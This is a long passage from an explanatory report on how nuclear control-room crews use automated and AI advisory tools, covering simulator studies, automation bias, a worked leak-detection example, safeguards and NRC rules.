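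Whether more automation looks better depends on what researchers measure. *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared degrees of automation in a simulated steam-generator control task. The two with the best combined effectiveness were one in which the machine needs the operator's consent and one with high automation. If the consent version performs about as well as high automation, requiring a person's approval reduces effectiveness only slightly. But a combined score could hide a trade-off like the one in Qing's experiment, where the computer-based procedure would rank best on workload and worst on situation awareness.

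Older studies that Watkins and colleagues review also give mixed results. In a 2009 study, automation reduced operators' workload while they shut down a reactor, but not while they reset alarms. In a 2006 study, an automatic alarm reset was faster and took less effort, but experienced operators still preferred to reset alarms by hand.

The effects may also differ when operators work in a crew. In an NRC study, researchers observed crews training in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole control room and the plant's behaviour, after their plant had introduced computer-based procedures, an advanced alarm system and graphic displays. The new systems supported the crews' work and reduced their workload, and the crews liked them. They also changed the crews' structure and how members communicated. The researchers relied on observation and interviews, which can reveal such changes but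 can't show whether they make errors more or less likely.

### Showing crews what the automation is doing

Some designers hope to prevent misplaced trust by making automation transparent, meaning the display shows what the automation is responsible for, what it is trying to do and what effect it is having. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments that tested this approach with licensed crews on a full-scope simulator.

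The first two experiments concerned automation of individual components, such as controllers, protections and interlocks. An interlock blocks an action under certain conditions, such as starting a pump while its inlet valve is shut. On an ordinary display, the operator presses "start" and nothing happens. A transparent display would show that the interlock is active because the valve is shut. Making this kind of automation visible improved the crews' performance in both experiments.

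In the third experiment, a software agent took over executing procedures, and separate displays showed what it was doing. The earlier benefits did not recur. Skraaning and Jamieson therefore advise designers not to assume that transparency will help with automation that behaves like an agent.

One possible reason is that an interlock's display gives operators a single fact they already want to know, whereas an agent working through a procedure produces a stream of information that someone has to follow while also watching the plant. Watkins and colleagues cite an experiment by Skraaning, Eitrheim and Lau (2010) that is consistent with this. A transparent display improved operators' situation awareness and their trust in the automation but made them worse at detecting disturbances, possibly because they had two things to monitor. Skraaning worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent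 evidence.

If a monitoring tool's flag shows the measured temperature, the expected temperature and the sensors behind the estimate, it resembles the interlock display. Crews may gain nothing from a language-model agent's running account of its reasoning, which is closer to the agent displays in the third experiment. It would be safer to show that account only when an operator asks.

Experiments outside nuclear power have tested tasks closer to judging an AI's advice. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* includes six studies in which people responded to an agent's proposals, such as which unmanned vehicle to send on a task or how to keep aircraft apart. People doing these tasks can often check a proposal against a known rule, which control room crews don't have for an unusual fault.

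### Where and how alarms appear

The alarm experiment by O'Hara and colleagues, in which crews preferred fewer alarms but hardly performed better with them, tested more than the number of alarms. The work brought together Brookhaven National Laboratory, the Halden project and the NRC, which drew on its research into alarm design and operator performance when it revised its guidance for reviewing alarm systems. *An experimental investigation of the effects of alarm processing and display* describes three features that the researchers varied:

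- how far the processing reduced the alarms;
- whether the system suppressed less important alarms or ranked them by their importance at the time;
- whether alarms appeared on dedicated tiles, on a mixture of tiles and a message list, or within the displays that operators use to follow the plant.

A plant that adds AI flags to a control room faces the same choice between putting them in a separate window and putting them on the process display. Flags in a separate window are easy to ignore, and operators have to look away from the process to read them. A flag beside the relevant pump on the process display is easier to check against other readings, but only people who have opened that display will see it.

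### Licensed operators with false readings

In *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (2019), Adams, Murchison and Bruneau of Sandia National Laboratories tested how licensed operators respond when a cyberattack makes control room displays wrong. Their pilot study had one crew of two, a supervisor and a reactor operator, who spent three days on a full-scope simulator at Idaho National Laboratory.

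The researchers used two kinds of accident. In one, two valves that should have stayed shut opened over 20 seconds and stuck open. Water from the high-pressure reactor circuit then flowed into a cooling system built for much lower pressure. In the other, a relief valve stuck open, as at Three Mile Island. The crew faced each accident once with true readings and twice with some readings falsely showing normal conditions. Other malfunctions between the accidents kept the crew from guessing what would come next.

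The core had enough cooling in every run. The crew's ratings of their workload and performance did not differ significantly between true and false readings. In a few runs, the operators said something was wrong with the indicators. They joked that one run might be a cyberattack, and another reminded them of Three Mile Island.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. With two people, the ratings could have revealed only a very large difference. The runs with true readings came first, when the operators were still struggling to find the right panels, so those runs probably seemed harder than they should have. Automatic safety systems also acted during the accidents, and the results don't separate their contribution from the crew's.

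The operators' account of their work may be more useful. They spent the first day trying to diagnose each accident, then went back to what they said they would do in a real plant, which was to follow the procedures and leave diagnosis until the plant was stable. If other crews work this way, an AI diagnosis in the first minutes of an emergency would arrive when the crew isn't trying to diagnose the accident. It could be more valuable earlier, when the crew is choosing an abnormal procedure, or later, when specialists are looking for the cause.

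The false readings resemble a missed fault because the affected displays show no problem. But when an AI tool misses a fault, the crew can still find it on accurate instruments. A tool that read the same false values as this crew would probably have missed the accident too.

### When procedures are not enough

Following procedures served that crew well, but it can also keep a crew on the wrong course of action. Andersen, Kozin and Maier (2018), in *Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios*, re-examined recordings of five licensed crews at Halden. The crews had three to five members, came from three plants, and each faced two emergencies in which following the procedures alone would not lead to the best outcome.

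In the first emergency, a small leak developed in steam generator 2, and then a tube ruptured in steam generator 3. The crew needed to isolate both generators to avoid releasing radioactive steam. But the strong signs of the rupture masked the smaller leak. Neither the procedures nor the displays made clear that generator 2 was also damaged, so someone had to look for more evidence.

Andersen and colleagues found signs of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for an existing belief and discount evidence against it. They concluded that the existence and design of the procedures made the bias worse. Some crews also made errors because they applied knowledge of their own plant to a simulated one that worked differently.

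The study was exploratory. The researchers searched the recordings for examples of biases they had already described and had no comparison group, so the results can't show how common the problem is. Watkins and colleagues cite a 2019 study with a similar finding, in which operators under high workload misdiagnosed odd instrument readings because they considered only one explanation.

No crew in Andersen's study had an automated aid, but the first emergency shows how an accurate aid could mislead. A tool that diagnosed a rupture in generator 3 would be right, but it would also confirm what the crew already believed and give them less reason to examine generator 2. If the tool instead reported that the rupture didn't explain all the radiation readings, the crew would have a reason to keep looking.

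### Students and licensed crews

Students are easier to recruit than licensed operators, so researchers can collect far more data from them. The 29 students in the main analysis of Experiment 7 encountered about 350 wrong outputs (six in each of two runs per student). Experiments with licensed crews are much smaller. If 20% of all crews would accept a certain wrong diagnosis, the probability that five crews would all reject it is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so a five-crew study could easily make the tool seem safe.

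Watkins and colleagues defend the use of students for simple procedural steps. In earlier experiments at the same facility, students and former operators had similar workload responses, though some details differed. The researchers had reduced the number of controls on the students' panels by 43% to make the difficulty comparable.

That evidence concerns workload, and the researchers accept that trust in automation may not carry over in the same way. Watkins and colleagues cite research which found that experienced operators tend to trust and rely on well-designed automation more than beginners do. The students used the automation for only one session, and their trust scores were in the middle of the scale even though it was highly reliable.

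### From procedure steps to AI flags

The automated procedures in these experiments resemble a diagnostic tool more than a trend-flagging system. A good diagnostic tool would usually be right, like the automation in Experiment 7, and the danger is that a crew accepts one of its occasional errors. Trend flags, however, may be mostly wrong. At the hypothetical monitoring centre, about 94% of flags were false, so staff would be more likely to dismiss a real fault than to believe a false flag.

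Trend flags are also harder to check than procedure steps. A procedure step identifies the valve and where to look, while a trend flag may depend on an expected value that isn't on the panel. The students' success in catching wrong outputs may not carry over to these conditions.

None of the experiments described here gave licensed crews a mix of correct and incorrect AI flags or diagnoses. Experiment 7 has the closest design, because people had to accept some outputs and reject others. It shows that beginners can catch many errors when already looking at the right instrument, but not whether licensed operators would question a plausible diagnosis of a real disturbance, particularly after a long run of correct ones. Watkins and colleagues list operators' interaction with AI as a subject for future research.

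Andersen's first emergency would be a good starting point for such a trial. Some crews could work without a tool, some could receive a diagnosis listing both damaged generators, and others one listing only generator 3. The researchers would record how many crews in each group isolated generator 2 and how long they took.

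## How an advisory role works from flag to decision

Licensed operators have tried an advisory tool on a simulator, but not in a trial that counted how often they caught its mistakes. In *Operator-in-the-Loop Study for a Computerized Operator Support System (COSS)*, Ulrich, Lew and colleagues (2017) worked with three crews from one plant, the third of which used a display with a live connection to PRO-AID, Argonne's fault-finding program. In one run, a small leak opened in a pipe that takes water out of the reactor circuit for cleaning. PRO-AID detected it within 18 seconds, whereas the plant's alarms would have taken 26 minutes. But PRO-AID couldn't pinpoint the fault or tell whether the pipe was broken or blocked.

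The crew found the early warning useful but worried that the highlighted equipment might draw their attention to the wrong information. They suggested that the display direct them to the reduced flow instead. In another run, a pump seal leaked too slowly to set off any alarm. The tool prompted the crew to look at the pump's pressures, and they diagnosed the leak within two minutes. Ulrich and colleagues relied on the operators' comments because they had too few operators for useful performance statistics.

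An early flag gives a crew time, but the plant still has to decide who receives it, what they check before believing it and what happens if they are busy.

### One flag, from a slow leak to the morning review

In a pressurised water reactor, an automatic controller keeps the pressuriser level steady by pumping in water from a supply tank. A small leak from the reactor circuit therefore lowers the level in the supply tank instead, but a second controller masks this drop by refilling the tank. The NRC's guidelines warn that operators may not know there is a problem as long as automation can keep a leaking tank full.

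Suppose the circuit normally loses 10 litres an hour through known leaks, which drain into a collection tank (the figures are invented). One evening a valve inside the containment building starts to leak another 30 litres an hour. Each refill of the supply tank adds 300 litres, so the controller now refills it every 7.5 hours instead of every 30. The level never falls far enough to set off the low-level alarm.

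At 2 a.m., after four hours of unusual readings, the monitoring program raises a flag. It shows the measured loss (40 litres an hour), the expected loss (10 litres an hour), when the change began and which sensors the estimate uses. The flag goes to the reactor operator responsible for that system, with a copy on the shift supervisor's screen.

If the operator is halfway through a pump test, the flag can wait, because a leak this small leaves hours to respond. The NRC's guidelines advise that automation should not interrupt people's work unless necessary. If no one answers within 30 minutes, the software prompts the supervisor to take the flag or assign it to someone else. If the reactor scrams in the meantime, the flag should move to a background list, because the crew will be following an emergency procedure.

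The operator then has to find out whether the circuit is really losing water. The U.S. Department of Energy (2015) reported on a project that simulated 20 faults in this part of a plant, including a failed divert valve and a faulty tank-level reading. A divert valve sends water to another tank, so if it leaks, the supply tank loses water even though the circuit is intact. The operator can use three readings to tell the possible causes apart.

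| Cause | Second level sensor on the supply tank | Containment sump | Tank that receives diverted water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak inside containment | Agrees with the first | Fills faster | No change |
| Leaking divert valve | Agrees with the first | No change | Fills faster |
| Drift in the first level sensor | Disagrees with the first | No change | No change |

The crew can also calculate a water balance. Woodruff and Holland helped write an early computer program for this, which compared the water lost from the cooling system with the water that had reached the leakage collection system. In simplified form:

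unexplained leakage = (water lost − water collected from known leaks) / time

Over four hours, the supply tank has lost 160 litres and the collection tank has gained 40, so the unexplained leakage is (160 − 40) / 4, or 30 litres an hour. This water balance matches the flag but is a weak check, because it uses the same level sensor as the monitoring program. The sump, a pit that collects water inside containment, provides independent evidence. An NRC document on leakage describes confirming a result by checking the sump's level or how often its pumps run. A busy operator should check the sump first, especially during a change of power, when the water expands or contracts and makes the balance unreliable.

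The sump pumps have been running more often since 10 p.m. The supervisor judges that the leak is real and enters the plant's leakage investigation procedure, just as she would if an operator had noticed the trend. She bases her decision on the sump reading; the tool only prompted the crew to look. If the sump had been normal and the two level sensors had disagreed, she would have rejected the leak diagnosis and sent a technician to test the sensor. If she had not had time to decide, the flag would have stayed open with a time set for the next check, and the alarms and leakage limits would still have protected the plant.

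The operator records the decision and the reason, and the software fills in the readings and times. In the morning an engineer reviews every flag, including any the crew rejected or never answered, and marks each one correct, false or unexplained. Some will remain unexplained because, according to EPRI, plants sometimes have very small steam-generator leaks with no clear cause. Once such a leak is stable, EPRI advises resetting the alert to 4.7 litres an hour above the new baseline, so it can still detect a rapid increase. Without a similar reset, the flag in this example would stay on until someone repaired the valve, and the crew might not notice a second leak.

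### The argument that a person decides

Idaho National Laboratory developed the display that Ulrich's crews used. The laboratory argues in *A Computerized Operator Support System Prototype* that such systems can improve performance while the operator remains the "independent and ultimate decision-maker". *Computerized Operator Support Systems to Aid Decision Making* (2015) likewise calls them advisory systems that don't take control away from operators. Control rooms already have software with this limit. The computerised procedures in the APR1400, a South Korean reactor design, take no automatic control actions, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

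The argument for an advisory role is that the tool can't move a valve, and a licensed person checks its advice against independent instruments and acts under an approved procedure. By this reasoning, the person rejects wrong advice, and if the tool misses a fault, the crew is no worse off than before the plant had it.

Engineers can guarantee that the tool can't move a valve. The rest of the argument depends on people behaving the same way with or without the tool, and there are three reasons to doubt that they do.

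A crew with a trend-flagging tool may watch less closely. Suppose a crew without the tool would notice 80% of slow leaks in time, and the tool flags 70%. If the crew watches as carefully as before and misses leaks independently of the tool, the crew and tool together catch 94%. If the crew leaves the watching to the tool, only 70% are caught, which is worse than having no tool. To match the 80% it would catch without the tool, the crew must still notice a third of the leaks that the tool misses.

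A tool that flagged 90% of leaks would do better than the unaided crew even if nobody else watched, but every leak it missed would then go unnoticed until an alarm sounded. Better tools may also make people less careful. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a study of customer service at Alibaba, cites a finding by Dell'Acqua that workers often reduce their effort as AI tools improve.

The tool's diagnosis can also influence the crew's. An operator who reads "leak inside containment" may check only the sump and count a slight rise as confirmation. Showing several possible causes may not prevent this. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which people saw an AI model's two most likely answers to each question. This made them much more accurate when the model was right but gave no meaningful benefit when it was wrong. The analysis covered 122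 questions with low-confidence answers, where human judgement mattered most.

Finally, the supervisor may find it hard to justify dismissing the flag. If she dismisses it and the leak proves real, the record will include the computer's 2 a.m. warning. If she accepts a false alert, the crew loses only an hour. She may therefore investigate even when the evidence is against a leak, which is reasonable for one flag but not for ten in a night. The NRC's guidelines address a similar problem with computerised procedures by calling for training so that users are not reluctant to go against the software's evaluation.

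There seems to be no direct evidence on how often nuclear crews would feel this pressure. A record of their decisions could also have the opposite effect, leading operators who don't want to seem dependent on the tool to reject good advice. In an experiment described in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers followed an AI's advice less when a personnel evaluator could see how much they relied on it.

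### The case for a second watcher

The best reply to these objections is that people already miss things, especially at 3 a.m., and software doesn't get tired. Even students with a light workload in Watkins's last experiment missed many of the drops on their background gauges.

There is better evidence from medicine that a second watcher helps. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for growths that could become cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious areas on the live video. Randomised trials have consistently found that doctors detect more growths with this help, particularly very small ones, according to the review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*. Doctors using the software also removed 39% more growths of a type whose removal may bring no benefit, and nobody yet knows whether the extra detections reduce deaths from cancer.

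This answers the first objection only while the doctor or operator keeps looking. It also supports using AI to detect a problem more than to diagnose the cause. A doctor can judge a marked spot on a colonoscopy video at once. An operator has to check a leak diagnosis against several readings, and the AI's answer may affect which ones the operator looks at.

Another reply is that crews already influence one another, and a tool might challenge a mistaken belief they share, as in Andersen's study. To do so, it would have to use evidence the crew had overlooked. A language model that had read only the crew's log would probably repeat their mistake.

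A plant can make refusals easier to justify by writing down what counts as a sufficient check. For the leak, a rule might let the supervisor close the flag if the sump is normal and the two level sensors disagree, provided that someone tests the sensor within a day.

A more defensible argument is that an advisory tool is safe enough if the plant would stay safe even when the tool was wrong and the crew believed it. That depends on the plant's other protections and how much harm a mistaken action could do, as well as on a person making the decision.

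### Safeguards with some experimental support

The flag could show the measured and expected losses but hide the suggested cause until the operator has entered their own or chosen "don't know". *Automation Bias*, an unsigned web page, recommends this to keep the AI's answer from anchoring the operator's judgement. The experiments on making people think before they accept advice support this recommendation.

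*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) provides related evidence from 27 people. In the 206 trials where a person's first answer differed from the AI's, people switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 36% of the time when they were most confident. Confidence still predicted switching after the researchers accounted for whether the AI was right. A firm first opinion may therefore protect people from bad advice but also make them reject good advice.

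The safeguard takes time and could commit a crew to a wrong first guess. A two-minute delay is harmless for a slow leak, but in a fast disturbance the display should show the suggested cause immediately or leave it out.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people who answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers did not show the same uneven benefit as people who saw its top two answers. A control room display could similarly show the question "Is the sump filling faster than yesterday?" before it named a cause. This would take little effort, but the question would still direct the operator to one instrument.

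The raw trends appear beside the agent's conclusion. For the leak, these would be the supply tank, sump and diverted-water levels over the past day. Research summarised in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) indicates that people rely on AI less when checking its answer takes less effort than solving the problem themselves. This fits the result of Skitka's nuclear scenario.

The operators in Ulrich's study wanted to see how PRO-AID reached its results so they could check them, but warned that too many trend lines would cause "death by information". Showing three trends that distinguish between the likely causes is more useful than showing 30 that went into the calculation, though this selection may leave out the one that matters.

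### Safeguards that rest on engineering and judgement

The NRC based the guidance from its study of digital control system failures on standards, experiments, operating experience and failure records, and then had it peer-reviewed. But no experiment found so far has compared how licensed crews respond to AI flags with and without any of the following safeguards.

Plants can make the data link to the monitoring tool read-only with a data diode, which has only a transmitter at the plant's end and only a receiver at the tool's end. No signal can travel back, so neither a software fault nor an intruder in the tool's computer can operate equipment through the link. An engineer can verify that the link is one-way by inspecting the hardware.

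The main drawback of a data diode is that the tool can't request a missing reading or confirm that data arrived, so gaps and stale values become more likely. The crew's replies also have to reach the tool by another route. Bye asks how a plant can know that a system is confined, given that its outputs may have hidden links to operations. A data diode blocks the electronic route back, but an engineer who believes the flag can still call the crew.

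Qualified alarms come from instruments that a plant has shown to meet its requirements for safety use. If AI flags look the same, operators may give them the same authority, so *Automation Bias* recommends showing the flags in a different screen area and style, with a clear label.

The NRC's guidelines, by contrast, advise integrating information about automation into the main interface so that operators don't have to keep switching displays. Plants can partly satisfy both by putting AI flags in a separate panel that uses the same equipment names and symbols as the main display and lets the operator open the relevant plant screen from the flag, though the operator still has an extra panel to check.

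Estimates should also stay separate from measurements. Ulrich and colleagues tested a turbine control system, one version of which replaced a reading it classified as faulty with an estimate and notified the operator in a text message. An operator who missed the message would mistake the estimate for a measurement. Showing both the original reading and the estimate would avoid this.

**Expiry and escalation rules.** Without these, old flags pile up and urgent ones wait behind them. The NRC's *Change Notice 05-003* (2005) contains a good model for escalation, which its inspectors apply to unexplained coolant leakage without any AI. Once a month, the inspector takes the mean leakage over the previous three months and its standard deviation, s. New measurements then lead to action at three levels:

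1. nine measurements in a row are above the mean;
2. two out of three in a row are more than 2s above the mean;
3. one is more than 3s above the mean.

If the measurement errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, a given set of readings meets the three conditions by chance about once in 512, 650 and 740 times respectively. A plant that measures leakage daily would get roughly one false trigger a year from all three rules together, so the rules add very little to a crew's workload.

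In the invented example, if the unexplained leakage normally averages zero and s is 8 litres an hour, a reading of 30 exceeds 3s and triggers the third rule at the next measurement. The AI tool would give less than a day's extra warning if the plant measured daily, but up to three days' if it measured every 72 hours, so its value here depends on whether that extra time matters. The three-month average also rises with the leak, so the rules may miss a slow enough increase, as a model that retrains too often can.

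Deciding when a flag should expire takes more judgement. A flag might close after the loss rate has been normal for 12 hours, but the flag for an intermittent leak would then disappear from the screen whenever the leak paused for that long. Keeping expired flags in the morning review reduces that risk but gives the engineer more to read.

An empty flag panel can mean that the plant is healthy or that the software has stopped. The panel should therefore show when the program last processed a fresh reading, and display a prominent "not monitoring" message if that was too long ago. The NRC's guidelines advise warning users when a problem is beyond a support system's capabilities. For automation that works better in some conditions than others, they suggest a green, yellow or red code.

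The crew also needs to know what to do without the tool. For computerised procedures, the NRC suggests that the system could print a status sheet every minute so that operators can continue on paper if it fails. For the leak monitor, the backup might be an hourly log of the tank and sump levels. This would add work whenever the link drops, perhaps at a busy moment, and would require extra staff if nobody on the shift has time for it.

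Engineers who review flags learn about false alerts but almost nothing about faults the tool missed. Random checks of unflagged records help only a little when faults are rare. If one in 1,000 unflagged records contains a fault, an engineer who examines 20 a week will come across about one a year.

It is more efficient to start with faults that were found another way, such as through alarms, repairs or routine leakage measurements, and check whether the tool had flagged them. Engineers can also add artificial leaks to a copy of old data and count how many the tool finds. The first method leaves out faults that everyone missed, and artificial leaks may be easier to detect than real ones.

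### Oversight, insight and the loss of skill

Bye asks whether there can be human oversight without human insight. The answer depends on what the person needs to understand. He doubts that anyone can fully explain an AI system's inner workings, but thinks it may be possible to explain the reasons for its conclusions. An operator can oversee a flag about the supply tank without knowing how the software made its estimate, as long as she knows that a real leak would make the sump fill faster.

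An operator who doesn't know which reading could prove the tool wrong can only approve or refuse its advice blindly. A plant could test for this by showing operators a diagnosis and asking what evidence would change their minds. If most can't answer, requiring their approval adds little protection.

Operators gain insight into the plant partly through practice. Bye asks whether people can still step in after a long period of only monitoring, and whether a generation that has always reviewed a machine's work without doing that work will remain able to review it.

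The most direct evidence again comes from colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in Poland. The study compared procedures done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI became part of routine work. The doctors found a potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones. Differences in patients or season may explain some of the drop, since the researchers did not assign doctors to AI at random.

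Using AI during training may have a different effect. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI did better in their later colonoscopies. The study included only six doctors, so the result is very uncertain, but it suggests that a tool may teach beginners what to look for even if it makes experienced people less attentive.

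Nuclear operators have an advantage over these doctors because they regularly practise on simulators, where the plant can switch the tool off. The NRC's guidelines also suggest that operators use less automation during quiet periods to stay proficient. Another NRC document finds that automation whose level can change helped operators recognise and recover from its failures, but describes the research as limited.

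To give the crew practice at spotting trends themselves, a plant could have the monitoring tool keep recording its flags but hide the non-urgent ones until the end of the shift. This would be better than switching the tool off, which removes a second check on a running plant. Comparing the hidden flags with what the crew noticed would also show which problems each missed. Hiding flags could delay the response to a real fault, so the plant would have to limit the practice to slow trends that the alarms also cover.

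### Deliberately wrong advice

Bye also suggests giving operators good and bad advice in random order, which he calls a "wild idea". They could never simply accept the tool's advice, so they would have to stay mentally active.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more controlled version, in which an organisation secretly puts a mistake into the AI's advice and watches whether the user rejects it. The aim is to find people who follow AI advice on problems they would solve better alone. Companies already do something similar when they send employees fake scam emails.

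One objection to these drills is that someone may act on the false advice. Hunter and colleagues accept that some settings, such as the command and control of nuclear weapons, are too dangerous for live drills, and say that drills for those settings belong in a dedicated training environment. The same reasoning applies to a reactor's control room, where a real fault could begin during the drill.

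Live drills would also make the tool less reliable. If 95% of its diagnoses are normally right and the plant replaces one in ten with a false one, only 85.5% will be right. Operators would be correct to trust it less, and some might stop reading its advice. False entries in the plant's records could also mislead investigators after an event.

Hunter and colleagues also warn that drills may make staff anxious about being tricked, lead them to trust the AI too little afterwards or cause them to turn to unmonitored AI tools. They recommend explaining each drill afterwards and starting with a simple warning for people who fail. If many people fail, the organisation may need to change how it uses the AI, or remove it.

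Most of these objections are weaker when the drill is run on a simulator. The drill should include correct advice as well as wrong advice, because otherwise a crew that rejects everything would pass. The main weakness of a simulator drill is that operators expect trouble and may check more carefully than they would on a quiet night at the plant. Bahner's training experiment suggests that seeing an aid fail makes people check more, though not enough.

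### Comparing five advisory roles

EPRI's 2022 report on automation in nuclear plants uses a ten-level scale that separates monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. It puts online equipment monitoring at level 2, because people still generate the options and choose between them. It also notes that plants don't typically use the results of this monitoring for real-time operating decisions. A diagnostic tool does some of the work of generating options, and a tool that recommends an action comes close to selecting one. The table shows what five roles would mean for the leak, in order of increasing risk.

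| Role | What the tool would tell people | What people still have to do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering support | Water loss has risen by 30 litres an hour since last night | Investigate, and call the control room if necessary | The warning reaches the crew late |
| Second check on crew surveillance | The operator logged the tank as normal, but its trend is not | Find out why the two differ | Operators take less care with their own checks |
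| Prompt to consult a procedure | The conditions for the leakage procedure may be met | Confirm the conditions and decide whether to enter it | The crew overlooks a more suitable procedure |
| Ranked diagnosis | The most likely cause is a leak, then the divert valve, then the level sensor | Test each possible cause | The first cause steers the crew's thinking |
| Recommended action | Close a particular valve | Judge the diagnosis and the effects of the action | The crew disturbs a healthy system or makes a fault worse |

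The second check looks like the best first role inside the control room. Because the operator records an assessment before seeing the tool's, the crew keeps practising and the plant can measure how much the tool adds. The prompt to consult a procedure is also fairly safe, because the crew can check the entry conditions on other instruments. For either role, the plant would still have to show regulators that the tool won't distract operators, which Idaho National Laboratory's *Staying Ahead of the Curve* (2024) calls the main hurdle for its operator support system.

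A ranked diagnosis needs stronger evidence because a wrong diagnosis can do more harm than no diagnosis. A recommended action can be wrong even when the diagnosis is right. If the diagnosis is right 90% of the time, and the action is right for 90% of correct diagnoses, both are right only 81% of the time. Bye points out that AI engineers may be satisfied with answers that are right 94% of the time, while nuclear process control requires failure rates of around one in a million. A tool that the crew can easily check doesn't need to be that reliable, but tools that are harder to check should be more reliable.

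A crew can act on a recommendation before they know the cause of a fault if the action suits every likely cause. In Ulrich's leak scenario, PRO-AID couldn't distinguish a break from a blockage, but the display recommended the procedure for isolating the affected pipe, which let the plant keep running. When an action would help with one cause but do harm with another, the crew should wait until someone has checked the reading that distinguishes them.

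## What regulators require and how such a tool can be tested

No NRC rule specifically covers AI tools that advise reactor operators. To use the leak monitor in its control room, a plant would have to follow general rules about who operates the reactor, how a plant may change its equipment and how a control room should be designed for its crew. The NRC was rewriting many of its rules in 2026, so some of these may change.

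### Who may operate the controls

The NRC's regulation 10 CFR 50.54 sets conditions for reactor licences. Under paragraph (i), a plant may let only licensed operators, senior operators and supervised trainees manipulate the controls. The NRC's 2009 copy of the rule has the same wording, and Part 53, a new set of reactor rules, repeats it almost exactly, according to the eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations. Under paragraph (j), people may operate other equipment that could affect the reactor's power only with the knowledge and consent of the licensed operator at the controls.

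An advisory tool breaks neither rule because it doesn't operate anything. But the rules don't protect against an operator following bad advice, since the operator is licensed to act on it.

Section 50.54 also requires a plant with one reactor to have at least two senior operators and two reactor operators on each shift while the reactor is running, and software cannot replace any of them. Part 53 is more flexible. The NRC affirmed it on 25 March 2026 as a voluntary alternative to the older rules, according to Campbell (2026) in *Navigating Nuclear*. Under Part 53, a plant that depends on its operators to deal with accidents proposes its own staffing plan and must support it with human factors engineering analyses.

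A reactor developer could argue that AI monitoring justifies a smaller crew. If the NRC accepted this, the crew would depend on the tool and be one person short whenever it failed. The NRC's proposed rules for microreactors go further and would let applicants include remote or autonomous operation in their designs.

The rules on operators' own licences may also change. *The Future of Operator Licensing* (NRC, 2026) lists a planned revision, with a proposal expected in April. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that in September the NRC proposed broad changes to reactor licensing and oversight that would also apply to existing plants. That proposal may include the planned revision.

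### Changes without prior approval

Under section 50.59, a plant may change its equipment or procedures without the NRC's prior approval, unless the change alters the technical specifications in its licence or meets any of eight criteria. For example, the plant needs approval for a change that causes more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident, or that makes a new type of accident possible.

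A monitoring program that runs in an engineering office and reads a copy of the plant's data would probably pass review easily. It would need closer review if the plant rewrote its leakage procedure so that the crew consulted the program before checking the sump.

The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026, would let plants use calculated risk to show that an increase is no more than minimal. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* explains that a plant could cite its estimated frequency of core damage, along with its safety margins and layers of protection. The calculation would supplement the existing safety analysis.

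A risk calculation works well for a new valve with a known failure rate. For an AI adviser, the calculation needs a figure for how often the tool misleads the crew. Nobody appears to have measured that with licensed operators, so the risk estimate could depend on a guess even if it looks precise.

The proposal would also let plants change some of the calculation methods in their safety analyses without approval, if they follow an accepted programme for checking models and estimating their uncertainty. This matters for plants that want to use machine learning in their safety calculations, but it has little direct effect on a monitoring tool.

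NRC chairman Ho Nieh told reporters that the commission aimed to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to Power Magazine. Until that version takes effect, the existing section 50.59 applies.

AI may also help with the paperwork for these decisions. NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* lists a 2025 talk by Nuclearn's Brad Fox on how AI is transforming section 50.59 work. A plant could use one Nuclearn product to help judge whether another needs NRC approval. That would be a good reason to have an engineer write the evaluation without AI.

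### Human-factors review

NUREG-0711 is the guide that NRC staff use to review how well a plant's design suits the people who operate it. It covers everything from studying past events and analysing operators' tasks to monitoring their performance after the new design is in use. The most relevant part for an AI adviser is integrated system validation, in which crews similar to the plant's future operators work through realistic scenarios on a simulator. The designers set the pass criteria before the test.

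NRC staff use the guide when they review an application for a new plant or a licence amendment. A plant that adds an AI tool under section 50.59 does not submit an application, so the NRC may never do this review. Its inspectors can still examine the plant's evaluation later. The plant can also run the simulator tests voluntarily, and it should do so if the tool suggests diagnoses.

### The review of NRC guidance

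The NRC began checking in June 2023 whether its regulations could accommodate AI. Its October 2024 report covered the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to comply. According to the NRC, the framework is generally sufficient but needs clarification in some areas.

A Southwest Research Institute analysis found possible gaps in 71 guides, about one in seven, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Some of these guides assume that a person performs a task, while the regulations themselves usually require only that the task be completed. The largest group of gaps concerns periodic testing and monitoring, the work that a trend-flagging system is most likely to take over.

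Suppose a guide assumes that an operator reads a tank level once a shift. Using software as a second check on the operator's reading doesn't conflict with the guide. But if the plant wants the software's record to count as the reading, the guide doesn't explain what would make that acceptable. The plant would have to show, among other things, how it would find out that the software had stopped.

The analysis also found that training guides don't settle whether operators should still practise tasks that AI performs. The institute recommended checks on the AI itself that identify input data very different from the training data, detect abnormal outputs and keep errors from spreading. It suggested writing new guides on issues common to many AI uses instead of adding passages about AI to the existing ones.

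In Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI*, NRC data scientist Matt Dennis said the agency was considering a single central guide. He described the regulations as fairly flexible but said it was harder to establish how a plant would prove that an AI system is explainable enough to meet them. The rules may therefore permit an AI adviser without specifying what evidence a plant needs.

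### International guidance

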